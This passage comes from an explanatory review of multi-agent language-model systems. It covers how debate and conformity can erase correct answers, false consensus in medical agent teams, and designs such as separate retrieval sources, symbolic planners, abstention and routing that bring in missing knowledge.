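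The study's headline result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their experts. That range comes from comparing teams that didn't know who the expert was with the experts' scores in the last column. For Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall is $(47.5-28)/47.5$, or 41%. For teams that did know who the expert was, the same calculation gives a range of about 4% to 24%, although the paper's summary reports the 6.3% to 41.1% range for them.

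No real system could reach the figures in the last column, because it would need to pick a correct model for every question. The column also counts lucky guesses. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them is right $1 - 0.75^4 = 68\%$ of the time.

The teams compare much better with their best single model, coming within two points of it on four of the five benchmarks without being told which model was the expert. On MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini was far better than its partners, the team finished 10.5 points behind it. Discussion also beat a simple vote on every benchmark. It doubled the vote's score on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 was right about twice as often as any of its partners. Discussion therefore seems to have helped keep the strongest model from being outvoted in these mixed teams.

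Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four benchmarks, for example by 60% to 52% on SimpleQA. But the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert, and one of their prompts, apparently the one for SimpleQA, told the team that the expert's answer was "known to be correct". A developer without an answer key can't do this. The result shows that these teams usually deferred to the expert when they had a reliable reason to, unlike the teams on the survival tasks. This may be because teams can compromise on a ranking but not on a multiple-choice question. With only 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

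### Facts scattered among several agents

Sometimes no agent knows enough alone but the group does, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose one agent knows that the old brick soaks up rain, another that the boards block vapour, and a third that the ends of the floor beams sit in the wall. Each fact looks harmless by itself, and the danger appears only when someone puts them together.

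Pappu and colleagues tested it by dividing the expert's information among the four agents. The table compares the group's errors with those of one agent that had all the information.

| Task | Team, experts unnamed | Team, experts named | One agent with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 30.1 | 29.4 | about 15.8 |
| Lost at Sea | 30.9 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| Student Body President | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

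Telling the agents who knew about which item or candidate produced a clear improvement only on Student Body President, where each agent was the expert on one candidate and the team could ask the right agent about each. Ranking 15 items also requires the agents to weigh one agent's facts against another's.

Similarly, each of the five debaters in the *PACE* experiment rarely shared the facts that only it held. Pappu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Li, Naito and Shirado with 65 hidden-profile tasks, on which leading models failed to combine scattered information, and their failures were much like those of people.

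### When copies of one model discuss

When several copies of a model answer the same question, some may be right and others wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied what discussion does to the correct answers. They ran ten copies of a small open model for three rounds on two tests, GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. GSM-Hard has school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.

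In the debate, each agent read the answers and reasons of its nine peers before revising its own. In the self-correction control, each agent revised its answer without seeing anyone else's. In a second control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of the peers' arguments from that of a longer prompt. In all three cases, the most common answer became the team's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

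| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

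Debate usually beat a single answer, but it never beat self-correction, and it used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to agents adopting the majority answer, abandoning correct answers after reading their peers' responses, and outvoting the correct answers that remain. Their evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

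As evidence of conformity, they report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority answer of the previous round. This figure appears to include agents that already held that answer. It comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where on average 87.2% of the copies agreed before exchanging any messages. The growth in agreement is a better measure of conformity. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agreement rose from 58.4% to 83.5% with debate but only to 73.0% with self-correction, and the extra agreement did not make the answers more accurate.

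The most dramatic loss of correct answers was Ministral's on GSM-Hard. In the last round, agents that had been right abandoned their answer 70.0% of the time, while those that had been wrong corrected themselves only 10.7% of the time. Let $c$ be the share of agents that are right, $v$ the chance that a right agent changes to a wrong answer, and $r$ the chance that a wrong agent changes to the right one. After another round, the share is

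$$c' = c(1-v) + (1-c)\,r$$

If the two rates stay constant, $c$ settles at $r/(r+v)$. For Ministral, this gives 13%, close to the 14.4% of agents that were actually right at the end. Reasoning about unrelated problems also cut Ministral's accuracy well below its accuracy with self-correction, so peers' arguments were not the only cause of the loss.

The formula also casts doubt on Bertalanič and Fortuna's inference, from Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard, that the exchange helped individual agents and the vote then cancelled the benefit. The agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of right ones. Because about 60% of the agents were right, the group gained $0.40 \times 18.9 \approx 7.6$ points per round and lost $0.60 \times 12.9 \approx 7.7$, which left no gain for the vote to cancel.

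Bertalanič and Fortuna measure how often correct answers lose the vote by counting the questions on which at least one of the ten agents ended with the right answer. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, this happened on 53.0% of questions, 32.3 points more than the team's score. But large gaps also appear without discussion. On MMLU-Hard, Llama's gap was 24.3 points with debate and 41.7 with self-correction, partly because ten varied answers to a four-option question will often include the right one by chance.

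Maths problems give clearer evidence that discussion destroyed knowledge, because lucky guesses are unlikely. In 100 of 300 attempts at GSM-Hard problems, Ministral's copies succeeded with self-correction but failed with debate. In 96 of those 100, at least one debater had the right answer before the discussion began. In 56, more than half did, so a vote before the discussion would have produced the right answer.

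Small follow-up tests suggest that self-correction doesn't beat debate for every model. On GSM-Hard, the larger Qwen2.5-32B still scored higher with self-correction (63.0%) than with debate (58.6%). But on MMLU-Hard, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored higher with debate (90.0% against 87.0%). A mixed team of Llama and Ministral reached 62.0% with debate on GSM-Hard, far above a team of either model alone, but did worse with debate than with self-correction on MMLU-Hard. Most of these figures come from a single run of 100 questions.

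### False consensus in medical teams

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors during the discussion, whereas the clinical study by Jang and colleagues counted hallucinations in finished answers. The study by Zhu, Gu and colleagues ran six published medical multi-agent systems on six sets of questions, half of them about images such as X-rays and tissue slides. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and smaller open models, and all the agents in a group used the same model. A separate Gemini-3-Flash agent read the discussions at set points across 14,400 cases and checked for ten types of failure.

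In 16.6% of cases, and 36.1% on one set of radiology images, an agent stated a finding that the text or image didn't support. These errors usually appeared in an agent's first reading, and later agents often built on that reading without going back to the source. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and thought the picture showed an operation. The other agents adopted this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer.

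In 98.4% of cases, at least one agent repeated earlier views without re-examining the evidence, and the rate was above 94% for every model. The threshold was low, since one such turn anywhere in a discussion was enough for the case to count. Even so, when several agents agree on a finding, they may be repeating a single reading of the image.

Specialist roles often added little. In 42.7% of cases, an agent failed to give reasoning specific to its assigned specialty. For one microscope slide of cervical tissue, the system recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon but no pathologist.

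In 28.8% of cases, the agent that combined the opinions relied on the other agents' assigned roles instead of the evidence. In one case, two specialists kept the right answer about a pelvic scan, but the final decision followed the radiologist agent's wrong answer. In another, a radiologist agent correctly noticed enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two colleagues outvoted it. Neither job titles nor vote counts can therefore replace checking the scan again.

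The final decision suppressed a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases overall, but the rate rose from under 4% of first-round decisions to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Reliance on roles also rose, from 35.3% when the agents' opinions were first combined to 68.8% in the third round. These increases don't prove that extra rounds worsen the decision on a given case, because most of these systems stop once the agents agree, which leaves the hardest cases for later rounds.

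The individual rates are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's judgements. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six failures among the 200 it had passed. The audit also did not include the same cases without discussion between the agents, so it can show where errors passed through a group but not how many the discussion caused.

### Why a strong agent gives way to a weak one

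Two agents can help each other only on questions where one is right and the other wrong. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens when models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. For each pair of models, they imagined an ideal judge that is right whenever either agent is right. If $e_{\text{best}}$ is the error rate of the better agent and $e_{\text{both}}$ is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the judge would remove this share of the better agent's errors:

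$$\frac{e_{\text{best}} - e_{\text{both}}}{e_{\text{best}}}$$

The result ranged from 18% to 77%, depending on the pair of agents and the task, and was higher when the two models came from different companies. These figures overstate what the agents know. The agents only had to judge whether an answer contained a mistake, so whenever two of them disagreed, one had to be right. Two agents answering by coin toss would get 50%.

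Real debates achieved little of this potential. The table shows how well three pairs of agents did when they tried to agree. The F2 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms.

| Pair | Better agent alone | Weaker agent alone | Consensus debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 74.1 | 79.2 |
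| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 82.2 | 55.0 | 75.0 |

Debate helped when the two agents were about equally good. When they weren't, the pair did better than the weaker agent but worse than the stronger one, because the stronger agent sometimes gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement. Which agent was right had little effect on how the pairs settled their disagreements.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple game in which each agent's payoff is the probability that both end up with the same answer. A strong agent can earn that payoff by persuading its partner, but it earns just as much by giving in, and the truth doesn't affect the payoff at all. They then show what a judge loses when it sees only the messages that survive this process. If $X_0$ is what the judge knew at the start, $M$ is the full set of messages, $\Phi(M)$ is what remains after the agents drop their disagreements,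 and $R$ is the lowest error rate the judge can achieve, then

$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \ge R(X_0, M)$$

The judge does strictly worse if a discarded disagreement would sometimes have changed its verdict. This result, like Tran and Kiela's inequality, compares the best possible decisions, and a short summary might still be easier for a real judge to use than a long argument. The payoff for agreeing is also an assumption, since nobody rewarded these agents for it. A strong agent might give way simply because it can't detect that its partner has less knowledge.

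### Attempts to curb conformity

A group could give more weight to agents that are sure of their answers. ReConcile, one of the systems in the medical audit, weights votes by stated confidence. This works only if confidence reflects knowledge, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that it hardly did in their small models. Before any discussion on GSM-Hard, each model gave at least 78% of its answers a confidence of 100 out of 100. Ministral's average confidence was 99.6 when it was right and 95.0 when it was wrong. On MMLU-Hard, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after self-correction for all three models.

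Limiting what agents read didn't restore accuracy either. When each Qwen agent saw two peers instead of nine, agreement was lower and the debate used less than half as many tokens, but accuracy was about the same and still below that of self-correction. Making the agents' first answers more varied had little lasting effect. On GSM-Hard, it lowered initial agreement from 58.4% to 49.5%, but after three rounds agreement reached 82.5%, almost the same as without the added variety.

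Pappu and colleagues let agents stay silent in any round where they had nothing to add. In teams that didn't know which agent was the expert, this raised the score on MATH-500 from 63% to 71% and on Humanity's Last Exam from 28% to 31%, but lowered it on SimpleQA from 51% to 48%. Silence may help when weak agents recognize that they are weak, which models often fail to do on factual questions.

Chen and colleagues made the debate cooperative instead. Two agents debate only if their first answers differ. Each must support its claims with quotations, which the system checks for an exact match with the source. Each also adds evidence the other missed, concedes correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own case and states its confidence. A judge then reads the whole exchange, including any remaining disagreement, so the agents don't have to agree.

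In all four pairings, the cooperative debate had a higher average score over ten runs than the consensus version. Its average ranged from 1.5 points below to 2.6 points above that of the better agent working alone. It also beat repeated sampling of a single model in a separate comparison with the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Some of these scores hide many false alarms. In the published single run on generated maths problems, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B had an F2 score of 90.1 with cooperative debate. Together with their other published score, this implies that the pair caught every faulty problem but that about 36% of their alarms were false. GPT-4o-mini alone had almost the same results. A plan reviewer that raised false alarms this often would object to many sound plans.

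## Designs that bring in missing knowledge or give it weight

A discussion can't supply a fact that no agent in the group has, and it can lose a fact that one agent does have. The table lists five designs that address these problems.

| Design | What goes in | What the checker does | What comes out | Extra cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | A question, and different documents or tools for each agent | Looks up evidence and compares it with the others' | An answer tied to sources | Searches, messages and duplicated evidence | False sources, and facts lost between agents |
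| Check outside the language model | A plan or problem in a formal language | A solver, simulator or test applies written rules | A valid plan or an error report | Writing the rules | A rule that nobody wrote down |
| Collaborative abstention | A draft answer | Other agents criticize or challenge it | The answer, or an abstention | Several more calls per question | Needless abstentions and errors that all the agents share |
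| Reviewer from another model family | A draft | A different model looks for errors | Comments or a verdict | Calls to a second model | Errors that both models make |
| Routing | A question and a list of who has which facts | A router picks the agent | That agent's answer | Keeping the list up to date | Questions that no agent thinks to ask |

### Agents with their own sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context. In a group, each agent can search a different collection.

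In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents debated whether claims were true. One searched a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the web. After each round, each agent could rewrite its query in light of the other's answer. The debate ended once the agents agreed and their answers scored well on relevance and on how far the retrieved text supported them. If that didn't happen within three rounds, a judge decided.

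With GPT-4o-mini, two agents without tools were right on 51.8% of claims, averaged over four sets of 200. Two agents with the same tool reached about 63%, and two with different tools reached 71.0%. A second kind of source clearly helped, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test one agent with both tools. Their single agent could search only a fixed collection and scored 44.0%, below the 47.0% the model scored without tools.

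A test of what collaboration adds has to give a single agent the same sources as the group. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, using a system called MADAM-RAG. It gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, all running the same model, and each agent answers from its document alone. An aggregator combines the answers, and the agents can then revise theirs for up to three rounds. The baseline is one call to the same model with all the documents in its prompt.

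The experiments used three sets of questions. In FaithEval, some documents contain false information. In AmbigDocs, a question has several right answers because a name is ambiguous. For example, Michael Jordan's birth year is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. RAMDocs mixes ambiguous names with false and irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

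| Model | FaithEval, no documents | FaithEval, one agent | FaithEval, group | AmbigDocs, one agent | AmbigDocs, group | RAMDocs, one agent | RAMDocs, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 27.3 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

The group did better in all nine comparisons, though only slightly on the mixed set. It also made far more model calls, with one per document in every round plus the aggregator's, and no baseline was given the same budget. For Llama on FaithEval, the later rounds of discussion accounted for only 5.3 of the 15.8 points gained. Most of the gain came from reading the documents separately and then combining the answers, which a single agent could also do by reading them one at a time.

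Two other comparisons that gave both systems the same sources favour groups. *MASS-RAG* (2026) gave a multi-agent system the same Llama 2 model and retrieved documents as Self-RAG, a single model trained to criticize its own output. The group scored 2.2 to 6.2 points higher on four tasks. *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training* (2026) tested 100 questions for US state transport departments. A single search put a relevant document among its first five results for 58% of questions. A multi-agent system put one among its first three for 94%, because one agent judged whether the evidence was sufficient and another rewrote the query if it wasn't. The baseline searched only once, so the gain may come from searching again rather than from having several agents.

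### When separate contexts help

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, controlled more of these differences. They compared two arrangements with the same subtasks, in the same order, and the same limit on the total number of steps. In one, a single agent kept everything it had read in view. In the other, a separate worker did each subtask and passed a short message to the next. They describe the benefit of the second arrangement as

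$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m)$$

where $M$ is everything a worker has read and $m$ is the message it passes on. $H(M \mid m)$ measures how much material the message leaves out, and $\Delta(m)$ measures how much information the next worker needed from it but didn't get. The weight $\beta$ is larger for stronger models, which are better at finding what they need in a long context. A short message therefore helps by removing distractions and hurts by removing facts.

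The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when separate workers replaced the shared context.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense rules | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (choosing products) | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
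| WorkBench (office work) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner, user's requirements | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

With separate workers, the strongest model improved little on any task and did much worse at meeting the user's travel requirements. These requirements apply to the whole trip, so a worker that books a hotel may need exact details from earlier steps. The small gain on ALFWorld disappears when the group is compared with an ordinary single agent that chose its own steps, which scored 90.3% to the group's 89.5%.

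Yu and colleagues didn't measure $\beta$ directly, and they classified the tasks by judging how much detail a message would need. The formula is therefore better at explaining the pattern than at predicting a score. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a strong model should split sources among agents only for a particular reason, such as confidentiality. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) similarly says that the benefits of specialized retrieval agents have to outweigh the drawbacks of extra messages and duplicated evidence.

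### When sources are wrong or conflict

Retrieved documents can make answers worse. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini was right 31.0% of the time without documents and 21.0% with all of them in one prompt. For the old brick house, a search might return several retailers' pages that recommend foil-faced boards and one conservation guide that warns against them.

Giving each document its own agent makes it harder for the other documents to outweigh that guide. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that had two right answers, one of which was supported by a single document. As they added documents supporting the other answer, accuracy fell by up to 8% when one prompt contained all the documents, but stayed steadier when each document had its own agent. When they instead added up to three false documents, the multi-agent system's accuracy also fell, but remained the highest.

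A group can also give the right answer while keeping false information that causes problems later. In the insulation case, if the agents' shared notes wrongly state that the wall is dry, the agents can still correctly answer a question about moving the radiators, but the error will show when they are later asked about the boards.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, tested for this with records from healthcare and disaster response. They divided each correct record into shared notes and private evidence for several agents, then added false evidence to the shared notes and to one agent's private evidence. Their system, ReGround, compares agents whose evidence conflicts and uses the other agents' evidence to identify the unreliable source. It then deletes any statement in the shared notes that the trusted sources don't support and answers from what remains.

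The table shows averages over seven models and three sets of questions, calculated from the published scores. The middle column measures how well the final notes keep true facts and leave out false ones.

| Arrangement | Finds the unreliable agent | Quality of final notes | Answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct record | 74.6% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary collaboration | 14.3% | 43.1% | 64.7% |
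| ReGround | 58.1% | 73.8% | 73.6% |

Dividing the record lowered accuracy even when the facts were the same and none were false. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.8% on medical questions that the shared notes could answer, and from 91.0% to 79.7% on those that also needed private evidence.

Wan and colleagues then took 100 medical cases in which the group had answered correctly but kept false information in its notes. When a model wrote a broader clinical plan from these notes, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record. Some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary variation between plans, but a correct first answer was poor evidence that the notes were safe to reuse.

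False shared notes did more damage when agents read them before discussing their private evidence than when they read them afterwards. Correct notes gave little advantage when read early, so agents lose little by reading shared notes later. ReGround's main weakness is that it depends on other sources to confirm a statement, so it can delete a true statement from the shared notes if no trusted agent has evidence for it.

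### Planners, simulators and tests

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. If having a pickaxe is a precondition for mining stone, the planner can't return a plan that mines stone without one.

Writing these rules by hand takes expertise, so *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) uses language-model agents to write them. In the paper's system, TAPAS, one agent turns a description of the field into objects, properties and actions. A second describes the starting state, and a third the goal. If the third agent needs a property that the rules lack, such as the colour of a block, it asks the other agents to add it. A solver then finds a plan, another agent carries it out, and a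 validator compares the result with the goal.

TAPAS solved 88.4% of problems in seven standard planning domains with GPT-4o. With the same solver and the rules GPT-4o had written, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 98.6% and GPT-4o mini only 18.6%. These two models had to describe only the starting state and the goal, but those descriptions determined whether the solver received the right problem. Most of GPT-4o's failures also came from errors in these descriptions. In one domain it misread which direction a property referred to, and in another it added conditions to the goal that the task didn't require.

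These tests provide little evidence about missing knowledge, because the descriptions given to TAPAS already included each action's preconditions and effects. They mainly measured how well TAPAS translated the descriptions into formal rules. Babu and colleagues also didn't compare the three agents with a single agent using the same model and solver, so the contribution of collaboration is unknown.

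Two smaller tests show that knowledge can still be missing when a solver is used. When a robot's battery level mattered, TAPAS solved only 70% of problems in one domain, mainly because an agent assumed a starting level instead of asking the user. In a simulated kitchen, TAPAS added closing the fridge as a goal only after it was given an instruction, written to imitate user feedback, to close the fridge in every task that involved one. Without that instruction, a plan that left the fridge open would have passed the check.

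If the rules for the insulation plan required only that boards fit the wall and have taped joints, a solver would likewise prove the flawed plan valid. An independently written rulebook offers more protection, which is why the building-code checker in the structural design study was useful. Simulators and software tests have the same limit. For example, a simulator that leaves out moisture can't predict rot.

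In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) use a symbolic planner to direct language-model agents. The planner chooses a sequence of travel bookings, and an agent makes each one. Another module checks each booking for conflicts, such as a taxi that reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. If it finds a conflict, the system cancels that booking, keeps the others and plans again.

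The planner's formal model contains no budget, although the booking agent receives one. If the planned hotel is too expensive, the agent books a cheaper one, and the planner has to revise the rest of the trip around it. If nothing affordable is available, the system can't recover, because it can't yet undo earlier bookings to free up money. Daneshi and colleagues suggest that an agent could tell the planner which information its model lacks. That would help with a budget the agent has received, but not with a rule that neither the agent nor the planner has. The paper demonstrates the system but reports no success rates.

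### Abstaining after other agents object

A group that can't fill a knowledge gap may still detect it. Feng and colleagues tested two ways to do this in 2024. In Cooperate, several reviewers comment on an answer, and a judge model uses the comments to accept it or abstain. In Compete, other models write alternative answers with supporting passages. The original model answers again with each passage in view, and abstains if its answer changes in most cases. The idea is that a model is more likely to keep an answer based on firm knowledge than one it guessed.

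These methods had the highest accuracy on answered questions in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. But a method can reach high accuracy by answering very few questions, so the table shows the share of all MMLU questions ChatGPT got right and wrong, and how often it withheld an answer that would have been right. The figures are calculated from the published scores. The baseline asks one model several times and abstains if too few answers agree.

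| Method | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | 61% | 19% | 7% | 42 | 5 |
| Cooperate, same-model reviewers | 54% | 10% | 17% | 44 | 23 |
| Cooperate, different models | 50% | 14% | 20% | 36 | 8 |
| Compete | 32% | 2% | 38% | 31 | 27 |

Compete almost eliminated wrong answers, but it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions, and more than half of those abstentions were unnecessary. It has the lowest score in the table with a one-point penalty for wrong answers and the highest with a three-point penalty. A hospital might accept this trade-off for drug doses, but a travel website probably wouldn't. Compete also can't detect an error that the model makes with high confidence. If an agent has high confidence that foil-faced boards suit every wall, a challenge may not change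 its answer.

The models in this test are now old, and more recent results suggest that a single model can achieve a similar trade-off. In the check by Kalai and colleagues, for example, a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. In a new test, Compete would need to outperform this method, which takes much less compute.

*MC-Search* (2026) shows why developers should report how often a system answers. It told models to answer only when confident. Given only one retrieved passage, strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro often judged the evidence insufficient and abstained, which made their accuracy look better than it was.

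Feng and colleagues also tested a sequence in which the model abstains, searches for a document, and abstains again if it still isn't confident. This cut the error rate by up to 56.6%. They also applied the abstention methods to each part of questions that needed three linked facts, and the final error rate was 67% to 81% lower than with the best alternative. An agent could likewise abstain from only part of a plan, for example by declining to choose the boards while still measuring the walls.

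### A reviewer from another model family

A reviewer from another model family may have facts that the planner lacks, but the results from Cooperate show that using one doesn't always help. The table gives the net score (right minus wrong answers) with same-model and different-model reviewers. The second task was to identify propaganda techniques in news articles.

| Model that answers | MMLU, same model | MMLU, different models | Propaganda, same model | Propaganda, different models |
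|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.9 | 21.3 | −9.5 | −14.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0 | 26.2 | −25.0 | −12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 43.6 | 36.2 | 7.0 | 32.1 |

Across all four tasks, different-model reviewers had a higher net score than same-model reviewers in 8 of 12 comparisons. On MMLU, they helped the two weaker models and hurt the strongest. This would fit the idea that reviewers contribute most when they know more than the model they review, but the propaganda results don't follow the same pattern. The model also wasn't the only difference between the two groups, because only same-model reviewers first wrote a passage of background knowledge.

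Feng and colleagues suggest that a few small models could supervise a very large one with little extra overhead. The MMLU results give some reason for caution, since a small reviewer may lack the same facts as the large model, and more. Results from the more recent software design study slightly favoured a reviewer from another model family, but the study didn't count factual errors.

A company that has one vendor's model review another's drafts should compare the errors that remain with those left after a second review by the original model. It can't judge success by the number of comments or the rate of agreement.

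### Routing a decision to the informed agent

If the group knows which agent has the relevant facts, it can route the question to that agent instead of holding a vote. Otherwise, the group can dilute the expert's answer, as happened in the survival tasks even when the team knew who the expert was. Routing works best when the knowledge has a clear owner, as with a department's database.

*Fan Out or Relay?* (2026) studies agents that hold different tables. Each agent can see what kinds of data exist but can read only the rows in its own tables. The paper cites a 2025 study, PeopleJoin, in which agents gathered information from members of an organization. An agent that chose its next question after reading earlier replies did better than one that messaged everybody once. The first reply may show who has the next fact, though waiting for it takes time.

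A router can also choose the wrong source. *AgentCrypt* (2025) divided a set of databases between two agents, and the system selected the wrong database in about 8% of scenarios. If a plan needs five lookups and errors are independent, the chance that all five go to the right database is $0.92^5 \approx 66\%$. Adding column headings to the database descriptions may help the router distinguish similar databases.

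Routing is harder when nothing indicates to the planner that knowledge is missing. The insulation agent won't send a query to a moisture specialist about boards it has classified as suitable. A developer could instead write a fixed rule that sends every plan for a solid-brick house to an agent with moisture guidance and blocks the work until that agent approves. The specialist would then receive the whole plan, and the other agents couldn't outvote it. But the developer would have to know in advance that solid brick needs this check, and the specialist's false alarms could block sound plans.
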